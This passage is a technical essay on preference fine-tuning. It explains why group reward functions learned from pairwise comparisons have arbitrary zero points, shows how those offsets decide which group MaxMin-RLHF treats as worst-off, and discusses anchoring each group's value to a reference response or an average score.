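# Setting a common zero point for group rewards in maximin preference fine-tuning

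## Why learned rewards have no zero point

In preference fine-tuning, developers adjust a language model to fit the choices people make between pairs of its answers. Most methods use those choices to learn a reward function, which gives each answer a number. But people disagree, and a single reward function blends their preferences. Some researchers therefore learn a separate reward function for each group of people, then train the model to maximise the lowest expected reward of any group, which is called a maximin objective.

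Finding the group with the lowest reward requires comparing rewards across groups, and choices between pairs of answers give no basis for that comparison. They show how much higher one answer scores than another for the same group, but not where that group's scale starts. Similarly, two hikers whose altimeters haven't been set can each measure how far they have climbed since their last rest, but they can't use those measurements to tell who is lower.

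### How fine-tuning from human feedback works

The usual procedure has three steps. First, developers take a model trained to predict text from a very large corpus and train it further on good example answers. The result is the reference policy, π_ref. "Policy" is a reinforcement learning term that here means a rule π(y|x) giving the probability of each response y to a prompt x.

Next, developers sample pairs of responses from the reference policy and ask annotators to pick the better one in each pair. They then fit a reward model r(x,y) to these choices. The reward model is typically a copy of the reference policy with a new last layer that outputs a single number.

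In the third step they change the policy so that its responses earn more reward, with a penalty for moving far from the reference policy:

maximise over π: E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the responses that π produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The coefficient β sets how strongly π is penalized for differing from π_ref. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

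Fitting one reward function to everybody's preferences implicitly settles their disagreements. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) treats reward modelling under disagreement as a voting rule. In an idealised setting with unlimited data and no limit on the form of the reward function, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 80 per cent of annotators pick y1 over y2 nine times in ten, and the other 20 per cent pick y2 nine times in ten. In the pooled data y1 wins 74 per cent of the time, so the single reward function puts y1 clearly ahead, and training moves the model towards an answer that one annotator in five would reject nine times in ten.

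One remedy is to fit a reward function r_k for each group k, as *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does. The group value J_k(π) is the reward under r_k, averaged over prompts and over policy π's responses. A maximin objective is met by the policy whose smallest J_k is as large as possible.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its free constant

To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which statisticians have long used to rank sports teams from match results. For two responses to the same prompt it gives

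P(y1 beats y2) = σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A reward gap of 0 means that y1 wins half the time, a gap of 1 means that it wins about 73 per cent of the time, and a gap of 3 about 95 per cent. Each unit of reward gap adds 1 to the log-odds that y1 wins. Fitting the reward model means choosing the r that makes the annotators' choices most probable.

Now add to every reward an amount C(x) that may depend on the prompt but not on the response:

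(r(x,y1) + C(x)) − (r(x,y2) + C(x)) = r(x,y1) − r(x,y2).

Adding C(x) leaves the reward difference unchanged, so the predicted probabilities and the fit to any data set stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues put reward functions that differ only by such a C(x) into one equivalence class and prove that all members of a class predict the same choices. Their proof covers full rankings of many responses as well as pairs, so asking annotators to rank ten answers instead of two does not determine C(x). Changing the logistic function σ does not determine it either. Halpern and colleagues describe a wider family of models that replace σ with another increasing function of the reward difference, and C(x) still cancels in that difference.

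More comparison data does not help either. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward modelling with public chatbot arenas, where users' votes rank whole models against each other. One such arena had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. That many comparisons can determine the scores very precisely, but only up to an added constant. For neural reward models, the paper bounds the error in the difference between two rewards, which is the only thing such data could bound. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) notes that, as a result, a class of reward functions can reproduce the true choice probabilities exactly without containing the true reward function.

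Other kinds of data can remove some or all of these free constants. Sun and colleagues also study comparisons between responses to different prompts. If annotators prefer an answer to one prompt over an answer to another, the two prompts' constants can no longer vary independently, and enough such comparisons leave a single constant for the whole reward function. One constant per group is still enough to invalidate comparisons between groups. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", have no free constant. These labels fix a zero on the rating scale, but two groups may still use that scale differently.

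Eisenstein and colleagues encountered the free constant in a setting without groups. They trained several reward models on the same preferences and wanted to combine the scores, for instance by taking the median or the minimum, to limit the damage from any one model's mistakes. They observe that the median and the minimum are "meaningless" if the models settle on different values of C(x), so they added a term to the training loss that pulls rewards towards zero. This raised no question of fairness because their models all estimated the same thing. Reward functions for different groups measure different things, so the choice of a common zero point affects what each group gets.

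Adding C_k(x) to r_k adds the average of C_k(x) over prompts to J_k(π). This average, the group's offset c_k, is the same for every policy, so the freedom in a group's value is a single number. The comparisons would be the same with an offset of 0, 5 or −200.

### Why nobody had to care with a single reward

With one reward function, the offset has no effect on the trained model. Adding C(x) to the reward shifts the objective by the same amount for every policy, so the best policy doesn't change. A longer derivation gives the same result and also shows the form of the optimum.

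For one prompt, the objective is the average under π of r(x,y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Define

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives r(x,y) = β·log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x). Put that back into the objective, and the terms with π_ref cancel:

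objective = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π_r).

The first term does not involve π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_r, so π_r is the optimum. Training multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by exp(r/β), then rescales the results.

Adding C(x) to r multiplies both the numerator of π_r and every term of Z(x) by exp(C(x)/β), so the factor cancels. Suppose β = 1 and the reference policy produces two responses equally often, with rewards 1 and 0. The optimal policy gives the first response a probability of e/(e + 1), about 73 per cent. With rewards 11 and 10, the probability is e^11/(e^11 + e^10), which is the same number.

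Rafailov and colleagues conclude that any member of the equivalence class will do for their purpose. Their method, direct preference optimisation, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The trained policy implies a reward of β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and they prove that each equivalence class contains exactly one reward function of this form. In a sense, this supplies the missing zero point by subtracting β·log Z(x) from the original reward, but that quantity depends on the reference policy and on β. A developer who chose a different β would get a different zero point from the same people's comparisons.

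### Comparable levels and comparable units

Economists studied this gap long before language models existed. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theory of collective choice used only individual rankings. In 1970 Amartya Sen replaced the rankings with a complete list of numerical utility functions, one for each person, and asked which features of the numbers a rule for social decisions may use. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) survey the theory that followed. Its central device is an invariance requirement, which they say Roberts (1980) explains best. One lists the changes to the numbers that carry no information, such as a shift in one person's zero point, and accepts a rule only if none of those changes alters its ranking of the outcomes.

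Levels are comparable when it makes sense to say that one group under one policy is better off than another group under another policy. Units are comparable when it makes sense to say that one group gains more from a change than another loses. Neither implies the other. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) define both precisely in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*. Here u_k denotes the values of person or group k.

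- If only levels are comparable, the ranking of outcomes must survive any change u_k → φ(u_k), with one increasing function φ for everybody. Stretching the top of the scale is harmless so long as it happens to everyone, and this destroys any information about the size of gains.
- If only units are comparable, the ranking must survive any change u_k → a_k + s·u_k, with one positive scale s for everybody and a separate origin a_k for each k. This destroys any information about who stands lower.

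Group rewards learned from comparisons fall under the second description, provided their units match. The offset c_k is exactly the individual origin a_k.

That proviso is a separate, nontrivial assumption. Halpern and colleagues write the Bradley-Terry probability as σ(η·(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2))), where η measures how sharply people's choices follow their rewards. Comparisons fix only the product of η and the reward difference, so a group of careless annotators gets compressed rewards even when it has just as much at stake. A common zero does not fix this. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove in their 1977 paper that, with no restrictions on the utility functions, a common but arbitrary origin adds nothing when each person's unit is free. For example, adding 1 to everyone's values, doubling group A's, and then subtracting 1 from everyone's leaves the other groups unchanged but takes A's values from u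 to 2u + 1, so A's origin has moved on its own. From here on, we assume that all groups share a common unit unless a passage drops that assumption.

### Three rules tested against separate constants

Suppose a developer has to choose between two policies, M and N, that affect two groups, A and B. Under M the group values are 7 for A and 1 for B. Under N they are 3 for A and 4 for B. The developer might choose the policy with the larger sum, the higher minimum, or the larger product. The table shows which policy the developer would choose under each rule when the offsets change. No annotator's comparison could reveal such a change.

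| Constants added | Sum (M, N) | Lowest value (M, N) | Product (M, N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8, 7: choose M | 1, 3: choose N | 7, 12: choose N |
| 10 to both groups | 28, 27: choose M | 11, 13: choose N | 187, 182: choose M |
| 5 to group B only | 13, 12: choose M | 6, 3: choose M | 42, 27: choose M |

Maximizing the sum selects M for any c_A and c_B, because adding these constants changes the total by c_A + c_B under both policies and leaves the gap between them at 1. A developer who adds up group rewards therefore needs only comparable units, not a shared zero point.

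Adding the same constant c to both groups' rewards does not change the maximin choice, because min(J_A + c, J_B + c) = min(J_A, J_B) + c. Adding different constants can change it. In this example, the choice flips from N to M once B's offset exceeds A's by more than 2. Neither group's preferences have changed, since N still gives B three units more than M does and gives A four units fewer.

The product is more fragile still. Multiplying out,

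(J_A + c_A)(J_B + c_B) = J_A·J_B + c_B·J_A + c_A·J_B + c_A·c_B,

so each group's offset acts as a weight on the other group's value. Even a shared constant matters. As it grows, the terms c·(J_A + J_B) swamp J_A·J_B and the product starts to rank policies as the sum does, which is what happens in the second row. With negative values the rule breaks down altogether, since two groups at −5 have a larger product than two groups at 4. John Nash's well-known bargaining solution does use a product, but a product of gains over a fixed status quo, as d'Aspremont and Gevers set it out in their survey, and constants drop out of gains.

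A theorem in the 1977 paper by d'Aspremont and Gevers leaves little room for a rule that protects the worst-off while ignoring separate constants added to each person's values. They consider rules that treat people alike regardless of who they are, rank one outcome above another whenever someone gains and nobody loses, and rank any two outcomes using only the values at those two outcomes. If such a rule also ignores the separate constants, it must be the sum. If the rule can instead use levels but not gains, and meets two mild conditions that the sum also satisfies, it must be leximin, the version of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the next-lowest person. They note that "the only source of discrepancy" between the two rules is the information each may use. A developer who switches from the sum to maximin out of concern for a badly served group is therefore also claiming, perhaps without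 noticing, to know something about levels that the comparisons never contained.

The developer can remove the offset by relaxing the independence condition. They pick a further outcome, measure each group's value there, and subtract this value, the group's anchor b_k, from J_k. Both values include the offset c_k, so it cancels: (J_k + c_k) − (b_k + c_k) = J_k − b_k. The ranking of M and N then depends on a third outcome, which violates strict independence.

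*Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach in a study of road traffic. A fixed delay before a driver reaches the road network changes nobody's choice of route, but it changes standard measures of how inefficient the traffic is. The paper therefore gives each traveller a reservation cost, the cost at which that person would stop travelling, and measures savings relative to it. It also relaxes independence so that the ranking of two outcomes can depend on the reservation costs as well as the costs in those two outcomes, but on no other costs. With common units, the rules that meet these conditions form a family that runs from the weighted sum of savings, through Nash's product, to the smallest saving as a limiting case. This allows maximin again, but only relative to the reservation costs, and the invariance argument works equally well for any other reference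 point that shifts with the group's own scale.

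## What a maximin objective does when the zero points are arbitrary

MaxMin-RLHF, the method that brought the maximin objective into preference fine-tuning, has no such reference point. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Chakraborty and colleagues fit the groups' reward functions, then repeatedly train the model for whichever group currently has the lowest value. The choice of group depends on the reward functions' offsets, though most of the method does not.

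### How MaxMin-RLHF picks a group

Developers often know which annotator made each choice but not which annotators have similar preferences. MaxMin-RLHF therefore first sorts annotators into groups with a form of expectation-maximisation, a technique that alternates between guessing hidden labels and refitting models to those guesses. The developer sets the number of groups and gives each group a starting reward model.

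1. Assign each annotator to the group whose reward model makes that annotator's choices most probable. The probability is the product of σ(r_k(x,y1) − r_k(x,y2)) over all the pairs the annotator judged, with y1 the response they preferred.
2. Refit each group's reward model to the choices of its current members. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until they converge.
3. Compute every group's value J_k under the current policy and pick the lowest.
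4. Make one update to the policy that raises the picked group's expected reward, less the KL penalty. The update uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Return to step 3.

Alternating steps 3 and 4 is a sensible way to raise a minimum. While group B is lowest, only a gain for B can raise the minimum. Once B overtakes A, the algorithm switches to A. With small enough updates, the policy settles near a point where the two values are equal or where the lower group's value can't be raised any further.

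Steps 1 and 2 use only reward differences within a group, and step 4 trains on a single reward function, so offsets affect none of them. The KL penalty is the same for all groups, so it can't affect which group is lowest. Only step 3 depends on the offsets, because it compares J_A + c_A with J_B + c_B.

The offsets come largely from accidents of training. Suppose the last layer of a reward model adds a constant bias to its output. The training loss depends only on reward differences, so its derivative with respect to the bias is zero and the comparisons never move the bias from its starting value. Changes in the model's other weights can also shift the general level of its rewards, and the comparisons don't correct this.

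A developer could deal with this by subtracting an anchor from each group's value before step 3. Chakraborty and colleagues don't mention centring or normalising rewards in their main text or appendices, and they don't link to any code.

A large enough difference in offsets reduces MaxMin-RLHF to ordinary single-reward training on one group's preferences. If c_B − c_A exceeds the largest amount by which A's value could exceed B's under any policy, A has the lowest number whatever the model does, so step 3 always picks A and the model trains only on A's preferences.

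The theoretical part of the same paper avoids this problem. To show that a single reward function serves some groups badly, Chakraborty and colleagues define a group's "alignment gap" as the best penalised value it could get from a policy trained for it alone, minus the penalised value it gets from the single-reward policy. Both terms contain c_k, so it cancels. Their lower bound on the gap rises as the group's share of the annotators falls and as its preferences become more distinctive. But their remedy ranks groups by raw value instead of by this gap, and the group with the largest gap may not have the lowest raw value.

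### What the experiments measured

The first test used GPT-2, a small language model, to continue film reviews. Four fifths of the preference data favoured positive reviews and one fifth favoured short ones. Training on a single reward function produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones.

The larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. Chakraborty and colleagues set up three pairs of groups with opposing preferences. P1A wants answers that a primary school pupil could follow, while P1B wants answers that only a doctoral student in the field could follow. P2A wants concise answers, and P2B wants full background information. P3A wants friendly, funny answers, and P3B wants unfriendly ones. Each pair had 60 simulated training users, split evenly between its two groups, and the sorting procedure had placed all of them correctly after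 four rounds.

The baselines were single reward functions fitted to mixtures of the two groups' users in ratios from 1:1 to 10:1. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the win rates, the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won when judged by each group's taste.

| Training | P1A | P1B | P2A | P2B | P3A | P3B |
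|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

With ten majority users for every minority user, training with the single reward function left the minority worse served than before. The problem was already present in the reward model, which predicted 72 per cent of the majority's choices on the P1 data but only 42 per cent of the minority's, worse than guessing.

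The comparison with the 10:1 row overstates MaxMin-RLHF's advantage, though, because its own training users appear to have been evenly split. Its advantage over the 1:1 row is 8, 2 and 3 points for the B groups. If each of the 50 prompts counts once, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 7 points, so these differences are weak evidence.

Offsets don't affect the win rates, so the table fairly records whether each group liked the new model better than the old one. It can't show whether step 3 found the worst-off group. The experiments included no run with a constant added to one group's rewards, and no baseline that kept separate reward functions but chose between them at random. With only two groups, a method that alternated between the two might have done as well.

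### When the lowest group is also a small one

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with the lowest-reward group supplying between 1 and 20 per cent of the comparisons. MaxMin-RLHF served this minority worse as its share shrank, and the two groups reached rough parity only when the share was about 20 per cent. They attribute this to sample size, because MaxMin-RLHF fits each reward function to one group's comparisons alone and the error bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons.

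SharedRep-RLHF, an alternative to MaxMin-RLHF, passes the model's internal representation of a response through a layer that all groups share, and gives each group its own weights on that layer's outputs. Every annotator's choices therefore help to fit the shared layer. In a film-review task where the majority wanted brevity and the minority mostly wanted positive reviews, a 1 per cent minority scored 0.590 on average under MaxMin-RLHF and 0.687 under SharedRep-RLHF. A policy trained on the true scores reached 0.808. On school mathematics problems, where the minority wanted explanations built from guiding questions, a 5 per cent minority scored 0.137 under MaxMin-RLHF and 0.288 under SharedRep-RLHF. Once the minority reached 15 per cent on that task, MaxMin-RLHF scored higher, with 0.317 against 0.277.

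Scarce data is a plausible cause of these results, but the two methods also differ in their offsets. MaxMin-RLHF trains a separate output for each group, while SharedRep-RLHF routes both groups through one layer, so their reward levels are arbitrary in different ways. The methods may therefore have picked different groups to train for. This is worth checking because, in the film-review results at the 1 per cent setting, the majority also scored much lower under MaxMin-RLHF (0.445) than under SharedRep-RLHF (0.693), although it supplied 99 per cent of the data. That could happen if training spent most of its updates on a badly fitted minority reward, or if arbitrary offsets kept the minority lowest throughout. Logging which group step 3 picked, or repeating the run with a constant added to one reward model, would help to separate the two explanations.

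In a third experiment, on dialogue, the zero point affects which group counts as worse off. The majority's score was 30 per cent helpfulness and 70 per cent harmlessness, and the minority's was helpfulness alone. Two existing reward models rated these qualities. Mukherjee and colleagues call the majority the low-reward group because its average scores were negative. With a 1 per cent minority, for instance, MaxMin-RLHF gave the majority an average of −0.119 and the minority −0.038. If those reward models were trained on comparisons, as such models usually are, their zero points are arbitrary. Adding 0.5 to every harmlessness rating would raise the majority's score by 0.35 and leave the minority's unchanged. The majority would then be better off than the minority under all four trained policies reported for this experiment.

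### An example with four answers

We can calculate how the offset affects the trained policy in a small example with one prompt and four possible answers. R is a refusal, S is the current model's answer, and P and Q are new answers that training could produce. Two groups have compared these answers often enough to determine each group's difference in reward between any two answers.

| | R | S | P | Q |
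|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Group B | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, A picks Q over P about 88 per cent of the time, and B picks P over Q about 62 per cent of the time. B is evenly divided between the refusal and the current answer. Setting both rows to 0 at R is only a convention.

Let the developer train a policy that may randomise between answers, and ignore the KL penalty for now. Both groups strictly prefer P to R and to S, so moving probability from R or S to P raises both values. The maximin policy therefore uses only P and Q. Call the probability of P p, and add a constant δ to all of B's rewards:

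J_A = 3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 2p

J_B = 2.5p + 2(1 − p) + δ = 2 + 0.5p + δ

As p rises, A's value falls and B's rises, so the lower of the two is highest where they meet. Setting 5 − 2p equal to 2 + 0.5p + δ gives

p = (3 − δ)/2.5,

cut off at 0 and 1 because p is a probability. If the lines would meet beyond p = 1, B is lowest throughout and the policy always plays P. If they would meet below p = 0, A is lowest throughout and the policy always plays Q.

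| δ | Probability of P | A's value | B's value, leaving out δ | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | B |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | tie |
| 1 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | tie |
| 2 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 2.2 | tie |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 | tie |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 | A |

When δ changes from 0.5 to 3, the policy goes from always giving B's favourite answer to always giving A's. The sum of the two values is 1.5 larger for Q than for P at every δ. A developer who switched from the sum to maximin to protect B would still get Q if B's reward model happened to score every answer 3 units higher than in the first table.

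The value of δ would already affect MaxMin-RLHF's first update. Under the current answer S, A's value is 2 and B's is δ. If δ is below 2, the algorithm picks B and trains towards P. If δ is above 2, it picks A and trains towards Q.

A KL penalty narrows the range of outcomes, but the outcome still depends on δ. Suppose that β = 1 and, just for this calculation, that the reference policy gives P and Q equally often. Training for A alone would lower p to 1/(1 + e²), about 0.12, and training for B alone would raise it to 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), about 0.62. The penalty lowers both groups' values equally, so they are still equal at the same p. The formula p = (3 − δ)/2.5 therefore still holds, but with p limited to between 0.12 and 0.62 instead of between 0 and 1. A larger β would narrow this range further, but only by keeping the policy close to the reference policy for everyone.

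The penalised version also shows what the offset does to the balance between groups. The maximin policy always has the form

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp((w_A·r_A(x,y) + w_B·r_B(x,y))/β) / Z(x),

where w_A and w_B are non-negative weights that add up to 1. This is the policy that single-reward training would produce from a weighted average of the two reward functions. Offsets cancel from the expression once the weights are known, so they affect the policy only by determining the weights. In the example, B gets all the weight when δ is below about 1.4, the groups get equal weight at about 2.2, and A gets all of it above about 2.7. A developer who runs maximin on unanchored rewards is letting an accident of training decide how much each group counts.

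### What maximin can still rule out

As the example suggests, a suitable choice of offsets can justify any reasonable policy. A policy is weakly Pareto-optimal when no other available policy is strictly better for every group, and the set of these policies is often called the frontier.

Any policy π* on the frontier is a maximin choice if each group's anchor is set to the value that the group gets from π*, b_k = J_k(π*). Every group's anchored value under π* is then zero, so the lowest one is zero too. If another policy π had a lowest anchored value above zero, then J_k(π) > J_k(π*) would hold for every group, which is impossible because π* is on the frontier.

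Conversely, every policy that maximin selects is on the frontier. If another policy were strictly better for every group, its lowest anchored value would also be higher, whatever the anchors, so maximin could not have selected the worse one. The policies that maximin can select under some set of anchors are therefore exactly those on the frontier. The same proof holds with the KL penalty if penalised values replace the J_k throughout.

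In the example, taking π* = P gives anchors of 3 for A and 2.5 for B, a difference of 0.5. Taking π* = Q gives anchors of 5 and 2, a difference of 3. The formula for p reaches its cut-offs at these two values of δ. For a mixture of P and Q, the anchors differ by 3 − 2.5p, which is the same formula solved for δ.

Without a fixed zero point, maximizing the reward of the worst-off group rules out only policies that every group would want to replace, such as always refusing in this example. It doesn't determine whether to pick a policy that gives A nearly everything or one that gives B nearly everything. A developer who prefers a particular policy on the frontier can always find offsets that make it the maximin choice.

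### An attempt to identify the worst-off group without offsets

A lemma stated by Mukherjee and colleagues would remove the difficulty if it held. For each group k, π_k is the policy that would be best for that group alone under the KL penalty. According to the lemma, the worst-off group under the maximin policy is the one whose π_k has the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Offsets cancel out of π_k, so they cannot affect its entropy.

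But offsets affect which group has the lowest value, so the lemma cannot be right in general. In the penalised example above, A's best policy puts 12% of its probability on P and 88% on Q, while B's puts 62% on P and 38% on Q. B's policy is more even, so the lemma implies that B is worst off for every δ. At δ = 4, however, the maximin policy gives A a value of about 4.8 and B about 6.1, so A is worse off.

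The proof goes wrong where Mukherjee and colleagues rewrite each group's penalised value as β·log Z_k − β·KL(π ‖ π_k), as in the earlier derivation for a single reward, and then drop the first term. Dropping it is harmless with one reward function, but with several groups Z_k differs between groups, and it is the only part of the expression that contains c_k. Without that term, the objective minimises the largest KL(π ‖ π_k). Multiplied by β, this divergence is the group's regret, the amount by which the group falls short of its own best penalised value. Minimising the largest regret is a reasonable objective, which a later section discusses, but it is different from maximin. Mukherjee and colleagues also use the lemma to calculate how many comparisons a developer needs to identify the worst-off group, so that calculation does not apply to raw group values.

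### Fixing the constant by assumption

Theoretical work on the subject often settles the zero point by assuming a form for the reward function. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, are unusually explicit about this in their 2026 revision. They assume that each group's reward is

r_k(x,y) = θ_k·φ(x,y) + C_0.

Here φ(x,y) is a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes a prompt and response, and θ_k is the list of weights that group k puts on those features. For a language model, φ could be the model's internal representation of the text. The constant C_0 is the same for every group. It is set large enough to make all rewards positive, because one of the objectives is the product of the groups' values.

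Zhong and colleagues point out that C_0 cancels from every comparison and warn that different choices of it may lead to different optimal policies. Their guarantees all hold for a fixed C_0. Of the three objectives they study, only the product has an optimal policy that can change with C_0, because a shared constant does not change which policy has the best average or the best minimum.

Maximin is still not safe under this model, because sharing C_0 only moves the arbitrary choice into φ. The groups' zero point now depends on the origin of the feature space. Adding a fixed vector v to every feature vector doesn't change the reward difference between two responses, because θ_k·v appears in both rewards, so the new features predict the same choices with the same weights. But group k's value moves by θ_k·v, which differs between groups that weigh the features differently.

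Zhong and colleagues open their paper with an example that shows how much can depend on the zero points. Half of a population values three options at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Maximin picks the middle option as a compromise. A single feature can reproduce these rewards if the options have feature values of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the two halves have weights of 1 and −1, and C_0 is 0.5.

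Subtracting 0.3 from the feature moves the options to 0.2, −0.3 and −0.8. The rewards become 0.7, 0.2 and −0.3 for the first half, and 0.3, 0.8 and 1.3 for the second. The lowest reward from each option is now 0.3, 0.2 and −0.3. If the policy must choose one option for certain, as in the paper's analysis of this model, maximin now picks the option that the second half likes least instead of the compromise. Raising C_0 until every reward is positive would not change that choice.

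The conference version of the SharedRep-RLHF paper, by Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), takes a similar approach. It adds an acknowledgement that preference comparisons fix each group's reward "only up to a group-specific additive constant", then relies on a linear reward with no constant term to make comparisons between groups well defined. The formula does give a definite answer, but it measures every group's reward from a hypothetical response whose features are all zero. There may be no real text with such features, and there is no reason to think all groups would be equally content with that response.

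Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, whose 2023 analysis of a single linear reward underlies much of this work, subtract a fixed vector ν from the features when they define a policy's value. In both versions of their paper, Mukherjee and colleagues leave ν out to simplify the presentation and state that their results hold either way. The choice of ν doesn't affect the best policy for one group, but with several groups, subtracting ν lowers each group's value by its own θ_k·ν, which can change which group is lowest.

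How much the choice of origin can change the outcome depends on how the groups' weights are related. Groups with identical weights always get the same offset. If no group's weights are a combination of the other groups' weights, a suitable v can produce any set of offsets, and by the frontier result it can make any frontier policy the maximin choice. Zhong and colleagues assume that the groups' weights are combinations of a few shared directions. When there are fewer directions than groups, some sets of offsets are impossible, but their opening example needed only one direction.

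A developer with a linear reward can at least choose the zero point deliberately. Subtracting a refusal's features from those of every response to the same prompt would give the refusal a reward of zero for every group. Subtracting the average features of a set of responses would instead make the set's average reward zero for every group.

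## Measuring each group from a reference response or an average score

A refusal can also serve as the zero point for reward models that aren't linear. The developer picks a reference response y_ref for each prompt, scores it with each group's reward model, and subtracts that score from the group's score for every other response to the same prompt:

(r_k(x,y) + C_k(x)) − (r_k(x,y_ref) + C_k(x)) = r_k(x,y) − r_k(x,y_ref).

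C_k(x) cancels because the result is a difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this difference is the log-odds that a member of group k picks y over the reference response.

The group's anchor b_k is the reference response's reward averaged over prompts. A maximin objective needs only this average, but the developer should compute it on the same prompts as the policy's value, because the constants C_k(x) cancel only approximately when the two samples of prompts differ. A rule that compares groups on each prompt separately has to subtract the reference response's reward on each prompt.

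In the four-answer example, subtracting anchors b_A and b_B has the same effect as adding δ = b_A − b_B to B's rewards. The earlier formula for the probability of P becomes

p = (3 − (b_A − b_B))/2.5,

still cut off at 0 and 1. With the refusal R as the reference response, both anchors are 0 and the formula gives 1.2, so the policy always plays P. A's value is then 3 and B's is 2.5, which makes B the worst-off group. Raising a group's anchor makes the group look worse off, and over part of the range this moves the policy towards that group's favourite answer.

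### The log-sigmoid transformation

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) also apply a nonlinear function to the reward after the subtraction. They designed the method to combine the scores of separate reward models, each measuring a different property of a response, such as helpfulness or harmlessness.

Their derivation starts from what the trained model should do. Let G be the event that a response is good. The model should give the same responses as the reference policy, but with each one's probability reweighted by its chance of being good:

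π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·P(G | x,y)^(1/β).

With β = 1, this is the reference policy conditioned on the response being good. Training on any reward u with a KL penalty gives a policy proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(u(x,y)/β), as the first section showed. The two policies match when u(x,y) = log P(G | x,y).

The developer still has to define "good", since comparisons contain no threshold. Wang and colleagues count a response as good if an annotator would prefer it to the reference response. The Bradley-Terry model gives that event a probability of σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref)), so

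u(x,y) = log σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref)).

Far below the reference, log σ(t) is close to t, so each extra unit of reward adds almost one unit to the transformed reward. Far above it, the curve flattens towards 0. If one response beats the reference 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent, training on the raw reward with β = 1 multiplies the second response's probability, relative to the first's, by about 10. With the transformed reward, the factor is about 1.01. The transformation therefore limits the effect of small differences between very high scores, where the reward model is least reliable.

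To combine several properties, the developer adds up the transformed rewards. If the judgements on different properties are independent given the prompt and response, the sum is the log-probability that the response is good on all of them. Suppose one response beats the reference 90 per cent of the time on each of two properties, and another does so 45 per cent of the time on one and 99 per cent on the other. Their raw rewards have the same total, but the transformed sum favours the balanced response. Its probability of being good on both properties is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, about 1.8 times the other response's 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45.

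For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference response, because refusing is harmless enough. A refusal is a poor reference for helpfulness, so they instead sampled 64 responses per prompt from the model before preference fine-tuning and used the 85th percentile of the rewards. To estimate this percentile for any prompt, they assumed the rewards were normally distributed and trained two predictors, one for the mean and one for the standard deviation.

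They tested the method with a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and reward models of 220 million parameters. When they trained for one property at a time, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at every distance from the reference policy, according to two evaluators. It also produced fewer very low and very high rewards, and it made the model less likely to format answers as lists or tell users to see a professional, both of which the raw reward had encouraged.

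In the combined test, a response won if it beat the original model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The sum of transformed rewards beat the best of nine weighted sums of raw rewards. This evidence is weaker because the evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and may have shared the smaller models' errors.

In one ablation, subtracting the reference without applying the curve made no difference, as expected for a single reward. In another, applying the curve to raw rewards, with 0 as the reference on every prompt, did worse than using the raw rewards alone. Both a curved function of the reward and a minimum over groups depend on C(x).

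### From properties to groups

A developer could apply the same formula to groups by summing log σ(r_k(x,y) − r_k(x,y_ref)) over k. If one member were drawn at random from each group, the sum would be the log-probability that they all prefer y to the reference response. This assumes that their preferences are independent, which is plausible because they are different people drawn separately.

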